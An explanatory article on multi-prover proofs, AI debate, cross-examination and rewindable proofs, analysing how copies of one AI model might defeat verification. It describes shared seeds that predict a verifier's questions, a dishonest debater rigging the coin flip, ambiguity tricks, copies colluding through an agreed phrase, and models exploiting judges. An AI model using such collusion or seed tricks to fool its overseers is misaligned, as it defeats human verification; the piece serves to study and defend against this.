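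The copies can also use the seed to choose among all twelve strategies that lose on only one question pair. Each of the six pairs is the losing pair in exactly two of these strategies, so if all twelve are equally likely, the copies win with probability 5/6 on every pair. The verifier cannot reduce this probability by asking some pairs more often than others. The seed protects the copies against a verifier that adapts its questions, but it does not raise their best chance of winning against the original verifier.

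### Seeds that predict the questions

The averaging argument uses the same question probabilities π(q₁, q₂) for every seed, which is correct only if the seed is independent of the questions. Otherwise, the probabilities depend on r, so w(r) is no longer the chance of winning the original game and may be 1 for every seed.

For example, suppose the copies in the triangle game can reproduce the verifier's random choice of the first corner, i. They colour corner i red and the other two blue. The verifier asks the first copy about i and the second about either i or the next corner, so it never tests the edge between the two blue corners. The copies win every round without exchanging messages.

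Ben-Or and colleagues compare the provers to two suspects questioned in separate rooms. The interrogator relies both on the separation and on the suspects being unable to anticipate the randomised questions. Guan and colleagues likewise calculate their probabilities over the verifier's private random bits.

An engineer could break this condition accidentally, especially if the verifier is itself a language model. For example, a script might start the verifier and both copies with the same seed, and all three might begin their output with a number from 0 to 2. The verifier uses its number to pick the first corner, and each copy uses its number to choose its red corner. If all three runs use the same sampling method and give the three numbers equal probability, they generate the same number, and the copies win without deliberately predicting the verifier's choice. If the verifier's probabilities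 differ somewhat from the copies', the limit of (1 − D)/(1 + D) for Gumbel sampling still applies, so the copies would usually pick the verifier's corner. This is an inference from how sampling works, not a reported incident.

A partial leak does less damage. If the seed reveals k bits about the verifier's random choices, the copies can prepare a separate plan for each of the 2ᵏ possible values. Each plan alone gets a false claim accepted with probability at most the soundness error, so the copies' total chance is at most 2ᵏ times that error. If the soundness error is one in a million, a leak of ten bits raises the limit to about one in a thousand. For a single round of the triangle game, a leak of even one bit makes the limit useless, since twice 5/6 is more than 1.

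Giving the verifier a different seed from the copies helps, but they may still be able to work out a short seed. Suppose the verifier generates all its questions from a 32-bit seed, and the copies know which generator it uses and remember their own earlier questions. Each question a copy receives rules out about two thirds of the remaining seeds. After 21 rounds, usually only one or two of the 4.3 billion seeds are left, and a copy that can run programs could find them by trying every seed. The copies have about a 2 per cent chance of surviving those 21 rounds, and further rounds would hardly reduce it, because each copy would then know the other's future questions as well as its own.

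The soundness error applies when the verifier tosses real coins, even if the provers have unlimited computing power. A verifier can come much closer to real coin tosses by drawing its questions from physical noise in the computer's hardware and hiding them from each copy until it asks them.

### Random numbers in a saved state

The same averaging step appears in the theory of rewindable interactive proofs (RIPs), in which the verifier may restore the prover to an earlier saved state. Guan and colleagues explain in Remark 5.6 of their paper why they can treat the prover as deterministic. They fix an honest prover's random tape and include the tape in its state. A cheating prover that uses randomness amounts to a random choice among fixed next-message functions, so the verifier accepts it no more often than it would accept the best of those functions.

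The remark adds that the cheating prover's saved state must include the random tape. With a language model, this means saving the random number generator's current position along with the text. The remark does not explain what could go wrong otherwise, but one problem is that the generator could become a signalling channel. It typically moves forward each time the model produces another piece of text. If the verifier asks a question and then restores the earlier text but not the generator's position, that position depends on the length of the model's last answer, so the next answer may depend on the previous question.

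Fresh random numbers after each restoration would not carry information in this way. But the prover could then give two different answers to the same question from the same saved state, and the definition of an RIP requires it to behave as a single function.

### A coin flip that a shared seed can break

So far, all the provers have been on the same side. A shared seed can do much more harm in a debate, where one prover argues for a claim and the other against it, and the verifier relies on whichever of them is honest. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, describe a protocol in which two debaters, A and B, work through a long computation that involves chance. In each round they settle one bit:

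1. A states p, the probability that the next bit should be 1.
2. A asks a copy of B for a random number between 0 and 1, and B asks a copy of A for another.
3. A adds the two numbers modulo 1, which means keeping only the part after the decimal point.
4. A sets the bit to 1 if the result is at most p, and to 0 otherwise.

The addition protects the honest side. If the honest side's number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the dishonest side's number doesn't depend on it, the result is also equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. A dishonest debater therefore gains nothing by, for example, always answering 0.63.

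The dishonest side can manipulate the bit if it can reproduce the honest number. Suppose A is dishonest and both debaters' copies have the same weights and seed. B's copy honestly samples 0.37. A's copy can also sample 0.37, without revealing it, and answer 0.63. The sum is 1, which is 0 modulo 1, so the bit becomes 1 whatever p is. If A wants a 0, its copy can answer 0.62, making the sum 0.99 and the bit 0 unless p is at least 0.99.

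If B objects by stopping the debate, the verifier estimates the true probability for that round and compares it with p. The verifier never checks the two random numbers, so A wins if it stated p correctly.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example of what A could do with this power. A researcher wants a review of studies on caffeine and learning, and the debaters must decide which studies have clear flaws. For one study, A states correctly that a human rater would find such a flaw with probability 3/4. A fair random draw would exclude the study three times in four. If A controls the draw, it can choose whether to keep the study, and human raters would still confirm the figure of 3/4. With ten such studies, a fair process would keep all ten about once in a million reviews, but a dishonest A could do so every time.

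The attack is an inference from the published protocol, and it does not contradict the protocol's theorem. The theorem limits the chance of accepting a false claim to 2/5, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the copies to be independent and unable to communicate. Two copies with the same seed could be unable to communicate and still not be independent. The proof also relies on the honest debater sampling its number independently of everything else in the protocol. In a version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked with Lean, a program for verifying mathematical proofs, they replaced the two debaters' numbers with external randomness, which avoids the problem.

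Testing with honest debaters might not reveal the fault. If both copies honestly answer 0.37, the sum is double that, 0.74. Doubling a uniformly random number between 0 and 1 and dropping the whole part gives another uniformly random number, so the coin flips would look fair until one side began to cheat.

The averaging argument doesn't apply here, because it covers provers that all work together against the verifier. In the debate, the honest side's random number serves as a verifier's coin toss, so a dishonest debater that can reproduce it is like a prover that has the questions in advance. The engineer should therefore give each side's copy its own seed, hidden from the other side, or have the verifier supply the random number after A has stated p.

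Copies sometimes need to share a seed. In the commitment protocol of 1988, the second prover must announce the same r that the first used to hide its bit. Two honest copies with separate seeds would pick different values two thirds of the time, and the verifier would then fail to recover the right bit. The verifier must not know the shared seed, or it could work out the hidden bit immediately. Ben-Or and colleagues also allow the provers to replace the random string with a function that they can compute but the verifier cannot. An engineer who runs the verifier and also chooses the copies' seed loses this secrecy, but the soundness error stays the same as long as the verifier's coin tosses are independent of the seed.

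## Copies questioned separately in a debate

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge decides which answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018 for training models on tasks that people cannot check directly. The judge does not need to follow the whole argument, because each debater has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

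The two debaters are usually copies of one model, or close to it. In some versions, a debater can also question further copies of its opponent that have not seen the later part of the debate. An engineer must keep these copies apart for the same reason as the provers in a multi-prover proof. Unlike a multi-prover proof, however, the debate as a whole relies on one of the debaters being honest.

### How dishonest debaters used ambiguity

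Barnes, Christiano and colleagues studied debate at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 and described the work in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020). Their debaters were people standing in for future AI models. One defended the correct answer to a tricky physics question and the other defended a wrong one. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The researchers wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes.

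Free-form debates did not work well, because the dishonest debater could ignore awkward questions or change the subject. Barnes and colleagues therefore made the debaters split their arguments into short claims, and narrowed each round to one disputed claim. Dishonest debaters then relied on a statement X with two meanings. X was true in the first sense, but it supported the conclusion only in the second, in which it was false. If the honest debater challenged X itself, the dishonest debater claimed to have meant the first sense. If the honest debater challenged the step from X to the conclusion, the dishonest debater claimed to have meant the second.

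In one debate about a floating iceberg, for example, the dishonest side argued that when trapped air escapes, "the iceberg" sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. Displacement does increase if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, but not if it means the ice and the air together. An honest debater can ask which meaning the other side intends. But the rules allowed only 250 characters for an argument, and a complicated case can contain more ambiguous terms than a judge has time to sort out.

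### Asking a copy what it meant

Barnes and colleagues' remedy was cross-examination. A debater picks an earlier statement by its opponent and questions a copy of the opponent as it was just after writing that statement. The exchange takes place outside the main debate, and the questioner can later quote it to the judge. The copy has not seen any later objections, so it cannot tailor its answers to avoid them.

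In the worked example, the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, although there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It supports the claim by counting three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". This counts 5 twice, because "between" can be read as including 5.

| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | Primes in that range | Is the count of two correct? | Do the two ranges add up properly? |
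|---|---|---|---|
| Including 5 | 5 and 7 | Yes | No, they count 5 twice |
| Excluding 5 | 7 | No | Yes |

Each meaning makes one part of the argument false. In an ordinary debate, the dishonest debater can wait to see which part the honest debater attacks and then choose the meaning that makes that part true. With cross-examination, the honest debater first asks a copy to define "between 5 and 10" using the signs <, > and =. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater then objects that this range contains only one prime. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have objected to the addition instead.

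A copy could try to escape by choosing its definition at random. The rules counter this by letting the questioner ask the same question several times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show. If ten copies each pick one of the two definitions by coin toss, the chance that all ten agree is about 0.2 per cent.

This rule can also hurt an honest debater. If an honest model misstates its meaning once in a hundred answers, a dishonest questioner who asks ten times has almost a 10 per cent chance of getting a mistake to show the judge. Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but they give no success rates and were still refining the rules among themselves.

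### From PSPACE to NEXP

Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. Unlike the theorem that IP equals PSPACE, their result holds even when the computation uses a black box. Barnes and colleagues claim that cross-examination extends debate to NEXP, the class of problems a verifier can check by questioning separated provers.

Suppose a computation runs for 2ⁿ steps and the dishonest debater claims a false final state. In an ordinary debate, that debater must also state what the computation looked like halfway through. The honest debater then says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat the process on that half. After n rounds they are arguing about a single step, which the judge can check.

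This works only if the debaters can write out each state in full. If the states are too long, the dishonest debater can describe them only vaguely. Each half may then fit exponentially many precise halfway states, even though no single state fits both halves. The honest debater cannot ask enough questions to find out which half to attack.

Cross-examination changes this as follows:

1. The honest debater can ask a copy from the very start of the debate for any single bit of any state. The answer cannot depend on which half the honest debater will attack.
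2. For each bit, the copy has a more likely answer. These likely answers together make up a complete table of states. (If both answers are equally likely, repeated questions will soon expose a contradiction.)
3. The final state is false, so the table contains a faulty step. The honest debater steers the debate towards it.
4. If the dishonest debater describes that step as the table has it, the judge sees that the step is wrong. If it changes a bit, the honest debater asks fresh copies for that bit and shows the judge the contradiction.

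Babai and colleagues gained the same increase in power by making the second prover's possible answers a fixed table. In debate, the honest debater must also know where the faulty step is in an exponentially long table. Barnes and colleagues rely on the debaters being copies of each other, so that the honest one can predict what the other's copies will answer, or at least how likely each answer is.

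The dishonest side could prevent this prediction if all its copies shared a sampling seed that the honest side didn't know and used it to pick one of many false tables. Their answers would be consistent, but the honest debater would not know which table they came from or where that table was wrong.

Barnes and colleagues describe a related difficulty using rock-paper-scissors. Two teams of two play, and all four players are copies. Teammates must make the same move or lose, and they cannot coordinate in secret. If a team always plays rock, its opponents will predict this and play paper. If each player chooses at random, teammates match only a third of the time. Barnes and colleagues think the game has no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the teams use, at least one team would do better by switching. They worry that training with cross-examination could be unstable for the same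 reason.

If players on a team shared a secret seed, they could match each other's choices while staying unpredictable to their opponents. In a debate, this would help the dishonest side avoid exposure, so giving every copy a fresh seed is safer than giving each side one hidden seed for all its copies. Fresh seeds also protect the coin flip described earlier. This advice is an inference from the two protocols, which do not cover seeds.

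### A version for human debaters

People cannot copy themselves, so Barnes and colleagues designed a substitute with teams of two:

1. A and B debate while their partners, A* and B*, wait outside.
2. If A suspects that B's answer about an earlier statement was shaped by what happened later, A challenges it.
3. B* reads the debate only up to that statement and answers the same question.
4. A* reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which one came from B*. If the guess is right, A's team wins.

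If B has been adjusting its answers to whatever helps at the time, B* will tend to answer differently, and A* should be able to tell. Barnes and colleagues had not tested the method, and readers pointed out problems with it in the comments. A challenge lets A* read the whole debate but shows B* only part of it. A struggling debater could therefore call a challenge just to pass context to a partner.

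A blind guess also succeeds half the time. A team that has less than an even chance of persuading the judge should therefore challenge immediately, even if it suspects nothing. One commenter called this a fatal flaw and suggested asking B and B* a yes-or-no question, with A winning if their answers differ. Another replied that B and B* could always say yes. The verifier might prevent this by asking one of them the negated question, so that two yeses would contradict each other.

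This game is unnecessary for AI models because an engineer can give a copy exactly the text that its original had seen at a given moment.

### One debater writes, the other points

Brown-Cohen and colleagues formally define cross-examination (Definition 5.2). Both debaters and the verifier may question independent copies of either debater, and these copies cannot communicate. The verifier may read selected parts of the debate instead of all of it. With a language model, an engineer can run several copies or, with less compute, question the same model after removing the debate's earlier messages from its context, the text it receives as input.

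Their Theorem 5.3 shows how much work this can save the verifier. A claims that a computation gives a certain result, and B disputes it:

1. A writes out every step of the computation.
2. B names one step that it says is wrong, along with the entries that the step depends on.
3. The verifier reads only those entries and checks the step. It accepts A's claim if the step is right and rejects it if the step is wrong.

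Suppose the task is to count the complaints among 1,000 emails, and only a human can say for certain whether an email is a complaint. A writes down a running total after each email. B says that A went wrong at email 617. The verifier reads the totals after emails 616 and 617 and asks a person whether email 617 is a complaint. One human judgement settles the dispute, whereas checking the whole count would take 1,000.

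Let T be the number of steps in the computation and l the length of a question to the black box, which here stands for human judgement. The costs are then:

| Participant | Cost with cross-examination |
|---|---|
| Each honest debater | Time of order T log T |
| Verifier | Time of order l log T |
| Black box | A constant number of questions, however large T is |

An honest A always wins if its claim is true, and an honest B always wins if the claim is false. The factor log T appears because the verifier has to handle positions in the transcript, each of which takes about 10 bits for a thousand steps and 20 bits for a million. Without cross-examination, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use repeated halving, and the verifier's time is of order S log T, where S is the amount of memory the computation uses. Cross-examination therefore helps most when the computation uses a lot of memory.

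Theorem 5.3 covers a smaller range of problems than the earlier claim about NEXP, but its honest debater needs less computing power. Barnes and colleagues' argument allows the honest debater unlimited power, while in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol the honest debater does little more work than running the computation once, even against an opponent with unlimited power.

A must not be able to change its transcript after B has named a step. An engineer can prevent this by saving the transcript where A cannot edit it. Alternatively, the verifier can ask a separate copy of A for each transcript entry without mentioning B's objection. Honest copies will agree, because a computation without randomness has only one correct transcript.

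*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) uses the same division of labour to work out how much of a debate a judge must read. If a circuit of simple logic gates can compute the answer, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of gates. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, that number grows at least as fast as log n.

### Why debate needs an honest opponent

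The verifier can check so little because B tells it where to look. Suppose one of the 1,000 entries in A's email count is false. A verifier checking one entry at random would have a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it, and would have to check 950 entries to have a 95 per cent chance. If B honestly points to the false entry, a single check is certain to find it, but a dishonest B can point to a correct entry so that the check misses the error.

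The formal definition of a multi-prover proof requires it to resist every combination of cheating provers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition of debate (Definition 4.1) lets one cheating debater use any strategy but requires the other to follow the honest strategy.

| | Multi-prover proof | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who may cheat to get a false claim accepted | All the provers together | Only the debater defending the claim |
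| Who must be honest besides the verifier | Nobody | The opposing debater |
| Limit on success if both cheat | The soundness error | None |

Two copies that share only their weights do not weaken a multi-prover proof, because its soundness error already accounts for provers that cooperate fully. This reasoning does not apply to debaters. They also read each other's messages, so they lack the separation that limits cooperating provers.

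The debate can also fail without the copies intending any harm. Suppose a model tends to read sarcastic complaints as praise. A leaves those emails out of its count of complaints, and B makes the same mistake when it reviews the transcript, so it finds nothing wrong. The human judge would have recognised the sarcasm, but B never refers the emails to the judge. If A gets one email in 50 wrong, a checker with the same error rate but independent mistakes would miss only about one in 50 of A's errors, while a copy that always repeated A's mistakes would miss all of them.

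Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately. They acknowledge that AI models may not be able to do this, and they leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough. If the debaters are copies of one model, they are likely to mispredict the same judgements.

In the 2019 experiments, Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. She was fairly sure that the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could not find the flaw in the dishonest side's argument, which used Bernoulli's principle about pressure in moving fluids. Because the same person played both sides, the debaters had equal ability, but neither knew what was wrong with the argument.

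A dishonest debater can exploit such gaps by making an argument too long or complicated for either side to understand fully. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, eight of them wrong, and the honest debater cannot tell which. If it has to choose one half of the remaining steps at random in each of ten rounds, its chance of ending on a wrong step is 8/1,024, or less than 1 per cent. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) avoids this by letting the opponent estimate probabilities instead of locating the mistake. Honest arguments succeed under this method only if small errors cannot overturn them, which enough independent evidence can guarantee.

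### Will a copy expose its opponent?

Supporters of debate have good reason to expect copies to argue against each other, even with identical weights, because their rewards are opposed. If the verifier accepts A's claim with probability p, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give A a reward of p and B a reward of 1 − p. These always add up to 1, so the debaters cannot both gain by hiding a flaw. When A's claim is false, B can earn the full reward by naming a faulty step, and loses it by keeping quiet. One set of weights can play both sides because the role label tells each copy which side it is on.

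Copies also start with equal ability, which debate needs. In the discussion of the prover-estimator protocol, Irving argues that if A were a stronger or very different model, it could use arguments that B could not counter. If the two are similar and B can read A's reasoning or context, he thinks A should not be able to hide things from B. He says any such scheme needs a rule that guarantees "B knows what A knows".

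Identical weights do not guarantee this. One reader of Barnes and colleagues' write-up pointed out that two copies may spend their effort on different things. If they raced to solve separate puzzles, neither would learn much about the other's puzzle, even if it could see it. The reply was that the debaters could share activations, the intermediate numbers a neural network computes as it processes its input, as well as weights. A single network could have two output parts, one for each debater, or one output part that the engineer consults twice. B could then use whatever A had already worked out. But if A has not noticed its own mistake, its activations may not reveal the mistake to B.

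Chen, Kalai and Xi object to the assumption that one debater is truthful. In *How to Avoid Debate*, published in July 2026, they say debate requires properly motivated models, equal abilities and one truthful side. Using copies of one model makes the abilities equal. Having one truthful side depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may not be the case in every setting. Guan and colleagues add that debate in effect puts one powerful model on the verifier's side, while oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any model can be trusted. Both groups have built protocols that don't require a truthful prover.

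*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models were most persuasive when they defended positions they believed to be true, which is some evidence that lying is harder than arguing honestly. This helps a debate between copies only if the belief they share is correct. If both copies hold the same false belief, the one assigned the true answer has to argue against what it believes, and the same effect would make it less persuasive than its opponent.

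Opposed rewards apply only during training, when human raters judge some of the disputes. For later use, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest running the debate without human feedback and trusting A's answer unless B points out a flaw. B then loses no reward by staying silent. Whether it points out a flaw depends on its training, and both copies would share any tendency to stay silent.

*Proof of Collusion* raises the concern that debating AI models could cooperate against human interests even if their training gave them different goals. The essay is speculative, and its author says its arguments are not watertight. Copies might find such cooperation easier than unrelated models would, because a plan stored in the weights would be in every copy. For instance, A could put an agreed phrase in its transcript to tell B which faulty step not to challenge. No theorem about debate rules this out,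 because the theorems assume that one side is honest.

Opposed rewards have had mixed results in recent experiments. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared debate with a standard method in which an AI judge scores a model's answers. Under the standard method, the model learned to exploit the judge, and its accuracy eventually collapsed. Training the debaters against each other prevented the collapse and reached a higher peak accuracy. It is still unknown whether this would work on tasks without checkable answers or reduce deception. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites another experiment in which debate training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

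*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studied when a second model's criticism is useful, using five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on code and logic problems. Debate helped in three pairings, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the other two, debate had no effect, and the judges checked much less when they were given a critique. Removing the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique gave most of the benefit. A copy acting as critic may well be better than a weak judge overall but still miss the errors it shares with the first copy.

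### What each copy should see

Debaters benefit from seeing each other's context, but a copy under cross-examination must not see anything after the statement it has to explain. In the primes example, B can attack A's count more effectively if it can read A's reasoning. But if A's copy could read B's objection that there is only one prime between 5 and 10, it would define the range to include 5, and the cross-examination would achieve nothing.

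Removing too much context can harm an honest debater. Suppose it decides in its private notes that "between 5 and 10" excludes 5, then correctly counts three primes up to 5 and one "between 5 and 10". A copy without those notes might reasonably include 5 and count two, and the honest debater would seem to have contradicted itself. Barnes and colleagues' rule avoids this by copying the debater as it was just after it wrote the claim. Removing every message of the debate, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest, is safe for a transcript that has only one correct version, but riskier for a debate in ordinary language.

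The wording of a question can also reveal context. A copy asked "Does your range include 5, which you have already counted?" learns what the next objection will be. An honest questioner has no reason to word a question this way, but one trying to help its opponent could do so as a warning. The verifier can make this harder by writing the questions itself or by allowing only fixed wording.

If A and B share activations, A's activations may carry traces of B's objection even after the engineer deletes it from the text. To question A as it was before the objection, the engineer also has to restore the activations from that point.

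## One model restored to a saved state between questions

Cross-examination returns a debater to an earlier point so that it can't fit its answer to what came later. Guan and colleagues base a whole proof on the same operation. Their verifier questions a single model and restores it to a saved state before each new question. The proof needs no opponent and does not assume that any model is honest.

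### The prover as a function

A rewindable interactive proof (RIP) defines the prover by its next-message function P, which maps the claim x and the list of the verifier's messages so far to the next reply. A verifier that saves the model's state after a message m can ask question q, restore the state, and ask question r, receiving the replies P(x, m, q) and P(x, m, r). The second reply does not depend on q, because restoring the state removes q from the list of messages.

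The verifier may choose these lists as it goes along. Completeness and soundness error are defined as before, and a cheating prover may use any function P. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee is weaker than that of an ordinary proof, which must be sound against every prover. An RIP only has to be sound against provers that the verifier can restore, so its guarantee does not cover a model with storage outside the saved state.

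In the triangle game, a verifier with this power can pick one of the three edges at random, ask the model for the colour of one end, restore the model, and ask for the colour of the other end in the same words. A model that remembered the first question would answer red and then blue every time. The restored model gives each corner a fixed colour, so at least one edge has two ends of the same colour, and the verifier picks such an edge with probability at least 1/3. The soundness error is therefore 2/3, compared with 5/6 for two separate provers, and it falls below 1 per cent after 12 rounds instead of 26.

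With two provers, the verifier spends half its rounds asking both about the same corner, to check that they use the same colouring. A restored model has only one colouring, so the verifier can skip these checks and use every round to test the claim itself, which accounts for the improvement. This version of the game is an inference from the definition. A triangle is small enough for the verifier to ask about every corner, but restoring the prover becomes useful when there are millions of possible questions and the verifier has time to ask only a few.

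### How the answers become a written proof

Most practical proof systems start from an interactive oracle proof (IOP), in which the prover writes long strings and the verifier reads a few symbols of each. The strings may be as long as the computation they describe, so sending them takes a lot of communication. If the verifier instead asks an ordinary prover for one symbol at a time, the prover can make up each symbol to suit the ones it has already given.

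Lemma 5.7 in the paper by Guan and colleagues turns any IOP into an RIP:

1. The verifier sends its message for the round. The prover works out its next string, keeps it, and sends back an empty reply.
2. The verifier saves the prover's state.
3. It asks for the symbol at one position of the string.
4. It restores the saved state before asking for the symbol at another position.
5. It continues to the next round from the saved state, and returns to that state whenever it needs another symbol from the same string.

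To see why this is safe, let s(q) be the symbol that a cheating prover would give if the verifier asked for position q straight after the saved state. The symbols s(q) for all positions form a complete string that doesn't depend on which positions the verifier chooses, so a cheating prover in the original IOP could have written it. The verifier receives the same symbols in both proofs, so its chance of accepting a false claim is no higher than in the IOP.

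A cheating model may invent each symbol when the question arrives, without ever having written a string. This makes no difference, because the model still has exactly one symbol that it would give for each position. For the same reason, honest provers can calculate a symbol only when the verifier asks for it, which saves time or memory.

Restoring one model to a saved state before each of a hundred questions has the same effect as loading that state into a hundred copies and asking each copy one question. Guan and colleagues allow for this by counting questions the verifier asks in parallel as a single round.

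### Fixed tables and separate provers

In *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, first presented in 1988, Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser prove that separated provers can establish exactly the same claims as a written proof in the form of a table whose entries are all fixed before the verifier asks anything. Babai and colleagues used this theorem to prove that MIP equals NEXP.

One direction is easy. The table holds each prover's reply to every list of messages it might receive, so a verifier that looks up replies in the table gets the same answers as one that questions the provers.

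The other direction is harder, because several provers asked to read from one table may secretly use different ones. Fortnow and colleagues deal with this by using a great many provers. For an input of length n and a verifier that takes at most nᵏ steps, the method is:

1. The verifier puts 4nᵏ⁺¹ provers in a random order.
2. It puts each question to the next n provers in that order, and never uses a prover for two questions.
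3. If the n answers differ, it rejects. Otherwise it treats their common answer as the table's entry.

The majority answer to each question defines a table. The verifier accepts a different answer only if all n provers chosen for that question disagree with the majority. At most 2nᵏ⁺¹ provers disagree, and the verifier chooses from more than 3nᵏ⁺¹ unused provers, so the chance of this is at most (2/3)ⁿ for each question. With an input of length 100 and up to 10,000 questions, the verifier needs four million provers, and their disagreements add less than one in a trillion to its chance of accepting a false claim.

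Running one model four million times would be feasible, though expensive, unlike using four million unrelated provers. But if every run starts from the same saved state and receives the question in the same form, the answers already come from one table, so the verifier can ask each question just once.

### The cost of going back to two provers

Guan and colleagues also calculate what a verifier loses by replacing a restored model with two separate provers (Lemma A.7). The verifier questions the first prover and repeats one randomly chosen question to the second, as in the two-prover check described earlier. It rejects if the two answers differ or if the original RIP verifier would have rejected.

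Let e be the soundness error of the RIP and q the number of questions. As before, the second prover answers its one question according to a fixed function. Let b be the probability that at least one of the first prover's answers differs from the answer this function gives.

- If the first prover never departs from the function, the verifier is in effect questioning a restored model. The probability that this happens and the verifier accepts is at most e, and also at most 1 − b.
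- If the first prover does depart from it, the verifier's random check finds the difference with probability at least 1/q. The probability of a departure that gets through is at most b(1 − 1/q).

The sum is largest when b = 1 − e, which gives a soundness error of at most 1 − (1 − e)/q. For an RIP with an error of 1/3 and 100 questions, this bound is 1 − (2/3)/100, or about 0.993. Repetition can still reduce the error, but slowly. The table shows what it takes to bring it down to 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion.

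| | Restored model | Two separate provers |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the error in one run | 1/3 | about 0.993 |
| Runs needed to guarantee 2⁻⁴⁰ | 26 | about 4,100 |
| Questions in all those runs | 2,600 | more than 400,000 |

Two provers need so many runs because the first can answer 99 questions from the shared table and lie about the one that would show the claim is false. A single random check catches that lie in only one run in a hundred on average. The verifier does not have to check a restored model for such lies, because restoring the same state before each question makes its answers a fixed function of the question.

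The figure 0.993 is an upper limit for every RIP of this size, and a particular proof may fall below it. In the triangle game the limit is exact. The RIP version has an error of 2/3 and uses two questions, so the formula gives 1 − (1/3)/2, or 5/6. Two provers can reach 5/6 if the second colours the corners red, blue, red and the first changes one colour whenever the verifier asks about the edge between the two red corners.

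The verifier therefore benefits when copies of an AI model are identical. It can skip the consistency checks if the copies start from exactly the same state, use the same random numbers, and receive nothing that tells them apart. Copies with role labels or separate random numbers may answer the same question differently. The ordinary soundness error for separate provers still applies to them, but the verifier has to run the checks. This follows from the two lemmas, though Guan and colleagues do not discuss copies that run side by side.

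Saved states also make it easier to repeat a proof. As in the odd-cycle game, separate provers can gain by receiving the questions for several rounds at once. Fortnow and colleagues withdrew two claims from an earlier version of their paper because they had overlooked this. They give a game that two provers can win with probability 1/2 in one round. The provers can win two simultaneous rounds with probability 3/8, more than the 1/4 they would get by playing each round independently. Guan and colleagues avoid this problem by restoring the model to its initial state before each run. An engineer could also give each run its own copy of that state and do all 26 runs at once, since no copy would see another run's questions.

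### Claims that depend on human judgement

The theorem that MIP equals NEXP does not relativize, so it does not cover computations that consult a black box such as human judgement. Guan and colleagues want a proof that does cover them. Their example is a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and decides which laws the company has broken.

The theorem's proof turns a computation into polynomials and evaluates them at numbers other than 0 and 1. A person can judge whether an email is a complaint, but not when some of its bits are replaced with numbers like 5 or 17.

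A better proof could not remove this restriction altogether, because Fortnow and colleagues construct a black box for which the theorem fails. They use the claim that the box answers yes to every question of a given length. There are about a trillion 40-bit questions. Suppose the verifier has time to ask the box a million of them, and some provers convince it when every answer is yes. At least one question then comes up in no more than about one run in a million. If the box's answer to that question is changed to no, the claim becomes false, but the same provers still convince the verifier almost every time. In a debate, an honest opponent could show that the claim is false by naming that question.

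Guan and colleagues therefore restrict the claims instead of the provers. Following *How to Avoid Debate*, they require the computation to be robust. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the black box's answers are wrong. Later questions may depend on earlier answers, so an answer counts as wrong if it differs from the answer the box would give to the question actually asked. Guan and colleagues require robustness only on the given input, whereas Chen, Kalai and Xi require it on every input.

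Suppose 601 of 1,000 emails are complaints, and the question is whether more than half are. Changing any 100 judgements leaves at least 501 complaints, so the computation is 0.1-robust. To claim the opposite, a prover must falsify more than 100 judgements. If the verifier asks a person about 18 emails chosen at random, the chance of missing every false judgement is at most 0.9¹⁸, or about 15 per cent. The exact number of complaints is not robust, since changing one judgement changes it. The debate protocol described earlier can settle that count with a single human judgement, but only if one debater is honest.

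Chen, Kalai and Xi consider robustness a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes could overturn means little. They suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

This works badly for tasks in which everything has to be right. *How to Avoid Debate* opens with a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct. If the contract has 1,000 passages and three people judge each one, two wrong answers out of 3,000 are enough to change the verdict if both are about the same passage. By the formula that Guan and colleagues use, the verifier would have to check nearly 2,700 answers, while reviewing the contract directly takes only 1,000 checks. Asking more people about each passage does not bring the number below 1,000. The company records pose the same problem if a single document can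 prove a violation.

### Spot-checking a robust computation

For claims that are robust, the protocol combines a written proof with a small sample of questions to the black box:

1. The prover runs the computation and records every step, including every answer from the black box.
2. It encodes this record with an error-correcting code, which spreads the information out so that any two different records have encodings that differ in many places. It keeps the encoding and does not send it.
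3. The verifier reads a few symbols, restoring the prover each time, to check that the recorded answers really lead to the claimed output.
4. It picks some black-box questions at random, recovers them and their recorded answers from the encoding, and puts the questions to the black box itself.
5. It accepts if every answer matches.

The verifier can accept a false claim in three ways. The encoding may not contain a valid record, the verifier may recover the wrong part of a valid one, or the sample may miss all the false answers. Guan and colleagues limit the first two risks to 1/12 each and the third to 1/6, for a total of 1/3. To meet the third limit, the verifier must sample about 1.8/ε questions, or all of them if there are fewer than that. This number doesn't depend on the size of the computation, because robustness means that a cheating prover must falsify a fixed share of the answers.

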